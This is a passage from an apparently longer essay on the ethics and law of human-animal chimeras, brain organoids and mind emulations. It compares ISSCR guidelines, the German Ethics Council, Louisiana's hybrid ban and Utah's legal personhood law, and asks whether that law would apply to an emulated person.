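If a mouse's human brain cells have changed nothing about what it can do or feel, only the purity objection implies that putting them there was wrong. Applied consistently, the objection implies the same about a good deal of medical research. According to Porsdam Mann and colleagues, scientists put a human tumour into a mouse in 1969 to study cancer, and others later gave mice human immune tissue to study HIV. A defender of purity could accept that all of this was wrong, or she could say that brains are different. But a neuron is no more human than a tumour cell, so the difference must be that brains produce thought and behaviour, and the human cells have changed neither in this mouse.

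Even a change in behaviour may not mean that an animal has gained a new capacity. The German Ethics Council's *Human–animal mixtures in research* (2011) describes mice with the human version of FoxP2, a gene that affects speech. Their calls were lower in pitch and part of their brains had changed, but it was unclear whether these changes were related to the ability to speak. Lower-pitched calls do not give these mice a stronger claim to protection than other mice have.

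If the experiment is painful, defenders of purity and of sentience may both oppose it, but they will want different changes. A painkiller would answer the objection from suffering but leave the mixture of human and mouse as it was. Using ordinary mice would satisfy the defender of purity, but the mice would still be in pain.

Transplants early in development can carry behaviour from one species to another, though nobody has given a monkey a human mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment in which researchers moved part of a quail embryo's developing nervous system into a chick embryo, and the chick later made quail calls. The German Ethics Council thinks human cells are more likely to have such effects in a primate than in a mouse, especially if researchers add them before the brain has formed.

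Suppose the monkey learns to talk, and its keepers give it friends, books and a say in what happens to it. The objections from dignity and suffering then become much weaker. A defender of purity still objects, because she thinks the mixing itself was wrong. She would have no objection if a drug had given the monkey the same abilities without any human cells. But a laboratory that planned to infect the monkey with a disease would be doing it exactly the same wrong whether its abilities came from the drug or from human cells.

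Few laboratories would give the monkey what they owed it, so in practice all three arguments would usually count against making it. Once the monkey exists, the purity objection gives no guidance about its care. A defender of the objection shouldn't conclude that killing the monkey would restore the species boundary. She can avoid that conclusion by saying that making the monkey was wrong, and that what people owe it now is a separate question.

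Unlike the harmless mouse, an organoid in a dish contains only human cells. It doesn't mix species, so the purity objection would not apply even if the organoid grew large enough to suffer. The objection would apply only if somebody put the tissue into a rat. The dignity concern is mainly about the donor, who may have agreed to cancer research but not to biocomputing.

The argument from sentience depends on the empirical premise that the organoid may be able to suffer. Two researchers who agree about ethics can still disagree about the organoid if one accepts integrated information theory and the other looks for the functions of a mind. Growing more organoids doesn't average out the uncertainty. If each of a thousand identical organoids has a 0.02 chance of feeling (the invented figure from earlier), the expected number that feel is twenty. But because the organoids are identical, probably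 either none of them feels or all of them do.

### What research guidelines forbid

In 1994, a US National Institutes of Health panel approved a wide range of research on human embryos but unanimously opposed making human-animal chimeras. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that "extensive mixing" worried the panel, which also accepted research on ordinary animals. Later guidelines give more weight to what the animal might become and how it will live.

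The most influential international guidelines come from the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), a professional body. They are not law, but funders and oversight committees can use them. The rules on chimeras and organoids are in *Laboratory-based Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research, Embryo Research, and Related Research Activities* (2025). The ISSCR says its 2025 revisions concerned only embryo models made from stem cells, so the rules on chimeras date from 2021.

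Under these rules, researchers may put human cells into an animal's brain after it is born if an animal research committee with suitable expertise approves. The committee should know how ordinary animals of that kind behave. The researchers should start with small pilot studies, watch for changes in the animals' welfare and report them. The committee can withdraw animals from the study. Adding human stem cells to an animal embryo or fetus that will develop in a womb requires a specialised review. Researchers must also work in stages, stopping to check how far the human cells have spread before letting the pregnancy continue.

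Most of this fits a concern with sentience and capacities, as does the treatment of organoids. The ISSCR requires no specialised review for them because it knows of "no biological evidence" that they are conscious or feel pain. Basl would reverse the burden of proof, at least for research that aims to create minds. The ISSCR's approach is reasonable for a small piece of tissue that almost nobody expects to feel. It would be less reasonable for several organoids joined together, and the ISSCR itself warns that ethical issues may arise as organoids become more complex.

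The prohibited experiments are harder to explain with a single principle. Researchers may not interbreed chimeras that could produce human eggs or sperm, or transfer a part-human embryo to the womb of a woman or an ape. The ISSCR's reason is that such experiments "lack a compelling scientific rationale or are widely considered to be unethical". The ISSCR doesn't defend the consensus it cites, and people could hold that view for different reasons. Some might want to keep the species apart, while others might be concerned about a human embryo being conceived in a mouse, or about the woman who would carry the chimera.

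The German Ethics Council advises legislators, so its opinion is not binding, but it explains its reasons in much more detail. It rejects the purity objection, arguing that mixtures "cannot be prohibited simply because natural species boundaries are thereby crossed". It also argues that being unnatural does not make something wrong, since a pig's heart valve in a human patient is unnatural too and is not wrong for that reason.

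The Council gives some weight to the dignity of humankind, which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court recognises alongside the dignity of each person. It considers this a weaker argument than harm to an individual's dignity, and thinks it applies mainly when nobody can say whether a living being is human. The Council therefore wants to ban transferring an embryo to a womb if people could not tell "with sufficient reliability" whether it was animal or human. It fears that society would not know how to treat such a being, and that the being might feel it belonged nowhere.

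That last fear is about the being's own life, so anyone who cares about sentience can share it. The rest resembles the argument from moral confusion and has the same weakness, because classifying a being doesn't settle how to treat it. Extending the Council's test to emulations would raise the same problem with copy A.

In a dissent, one member of the Council asked why a being with human capabilities should have a lower status because people made it artificially, or because it has fur and walks on four legs. The member also mentioned humanised robots, and argued that answers about human-animal mixtures need to be consistent with answers about machines.

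The Council split 12 to 11 on whether scientists should be allowed to make the mixed embryos that the Vatican condemned, and the dissenting member accepted neither position. All of them agreed that nobody should implant such an embryo. On brain research, they were closer to the ISSCR. They thought it acceptable to put human cells in the brains of mice if the research was important enough, wanted a national committee to help assess such experiments on monkeys, and recommended banning them on great apes.

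A 2022 report on chimeric animals from the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, also treats animal welfare as a primary ethical issue. This puts it closer to the argument from sentience than to the objection from species purity.

### Louisiana's ban on hybrids

A 2009 Louisiana law makes it a crime to create a "human-animal hybrid", punishable by up to ten years in prison at hard labour, a fine of up to $10,000, or both. The text in FindLaw's *Human-animal hybrids* was current in January 2023. Arizona has a similar ban, which Counsel Stack's *Production of human embryo or human-animal hybrid* still listed in 2026.

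Louisiana's definition of a hybrid includes an animal embryo into which somebody has put "a human cell or cells". It also includes an animal engineered to have a human brain or "a brain derived wholly or predominately from human neural tissues". The table compares the ban with the two sets of recommendations.

| Experiment | ISSCR | German Ethics Council | Louisiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting human cells into a born mouse's brain | Permits it after review by an animal research committee | Accepts it for research of overriding importance | Permits it unless the brain becomes mostly human |
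| Putting human stem cells into a mouse embryo that will be born | Permits it after specialised review | Accepts brain chimeras only once organs have begun to form | Makes it a crime |
| Putting human brain cells into a born ape | Excludes apes | Wants a ban | Permits it unless the brain becomes mostly human |
| Making an animal that produces human eggs or sperm | Permits it if the animal can't breed | Wants a ban | Makes it a crime |

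Under this law, a scientist could go to prison for adding one human cell to a mouse embryo, even if she destroys the embryo the next day. Putting thousands of human neurons into an adult chimpanzee would not break it, although other laws may prevent that. Someone concerned about suffering would worry much more about the chimpanzee.

Some of the ban could rest on respect for human embryos, since it also forbids putting animal cells into them or transferring them to an animal's womb. Such respect can't explain the rule about the mouse embryo, because no human embryo is involved. The clause about brains might reflect a fear of trapping a person in an animal's body, but it applies whatever the animal can think or feel. The objection from species purity explains these rules better than dignity or sentience does.

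The law exempts mice with human genes, which laboratories use routinely, but only if the mice don't meet the definition of a hybrid. That definition also covers an animal embryo that has received component parts of human cells. A prosecutor could argue that a gene is such a part, so the exemption may protect less research than it seems to. Macintosh argues in *Chimeras, Hybrids, and Cybrids* that essentialism distorts the law in this area and obstructs science. Essentialism is the belief that each species has an inner nature that makes its members what they are. This belief would help explain why a single cell could matter so much.

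The ban applies to embryos and living animals, so it doesn't cover an emulation or an organoid in a dish.

### Would Utah's law apply to Helen's copy?

Under the Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024), courts, the legislature and other state bodies may not "grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" any of eleven listed items, including artificial intelligence, inanimate objects, bodies of water, land, weather, plants and nonhuman animals. The law concerns the legal status of minds in computers and does not address whether anyone may make them.

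The law took effect on 1 May 2024. In January 2025, the Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* asked a Utah court to rule on it, calling it "vague and unconstitutional on its face". Counsel Stack's *Legal personhood restricted* still listed the law as part of the code in 2026.

Suppose the clinic moves to Salt Lake City and copy A asks a court to recognise it as a person. Utah law defines a human being as "a member of the species classified as Homo sapiens", which copy A is not. But that definition matters only for the last item on the list, which excludes any other member of a taxonomic domain that isn't a human being. Domains are the largest groups into which biologists sort living things, and an emulation belongs to none of them. So this item would exclude a living *Homo floresiensis* but not copy A.

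The court would therefore have to decide whether copy A is an artificial intelligence, a term the law doesn't define. Copy A's lawyer could argue that engineers design an artificial intelligence, whereas copy A's intelligence developed in Helen's childhood and the clinic only copied it. The state could answer that copy A is a program that thinks and talks, which is what most people mean by the term. It could add that the computer running copy A is an inanimate object. The wording is unclear, but the state would probably win because the list seems intended to deny personhood to everything of this kind.

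Legislators may not have had emulations in mind. Idaho now has a similar law, and at a February 2022 hearing on a bill there, one legislator discussed a tree that owns itself. At a second hearing in March, the legislator discussed an orangutan with legal personhood and a robot brothel. None of these examples would help a judge decide about a copy of a living woman.

An emulation of Ruth could try a different argument, because Ruth is dead. It could say that it is Ruth, so it has been a legal person since her birth and doesn't need to ask for personhood. The court would then have to decide whether a person can survive as a copy. Even a judge who accepted the psychological-continuity account might conclude that Ruth had survived as something Utah bars from legal personhood. But if surgeons had replaced Ruth's neurons with chips one at a time and left the rest of her body alone, she would presumably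 still be a member of *Homo sapiens*. She would keep her legal rights, even though her mind might be exactly like the emulation's.

Copy A could still get some legal protection if it lost the case. States punish cruelty to dogs without treating dogs as persons, and Utah could make it a crime to torture an emulation. But copy A could not own the computer it ran on or sue the clinic in its own name. The law also rules out the limited kind of personhood that a company has. It is less clear whether the legislature could give copy A a single right, such as a right not to be deleted, because the law defines personhood as "the legal rights and obligations" of a person and does not specify how many of them amount to personhood.

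Under either capacity-based dignity or the argument from sentience, the court would need to find out what copy A can do and feel. Under Utah's law, once the judge decides that copy A is an artificial intelligence, no evidence about its mind can change the result. The law also lists nonhuman animals by name, so a talking monkey would lose its case even sooner.

*Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the *California Law Review*, notes that Idaho and Utah have also passed laws declaring embryos to be people. Some defenders of those laws argue that embryos have the potential to become people, and the article replies that some predict the same of AI. A legislator could answer that embryos count because they are already human. That would make the laws consistent, but they would also give an embryo that can't yet feel anything a legal standing that copy A could never have, even if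 copy A could tell a court why it was afraid.
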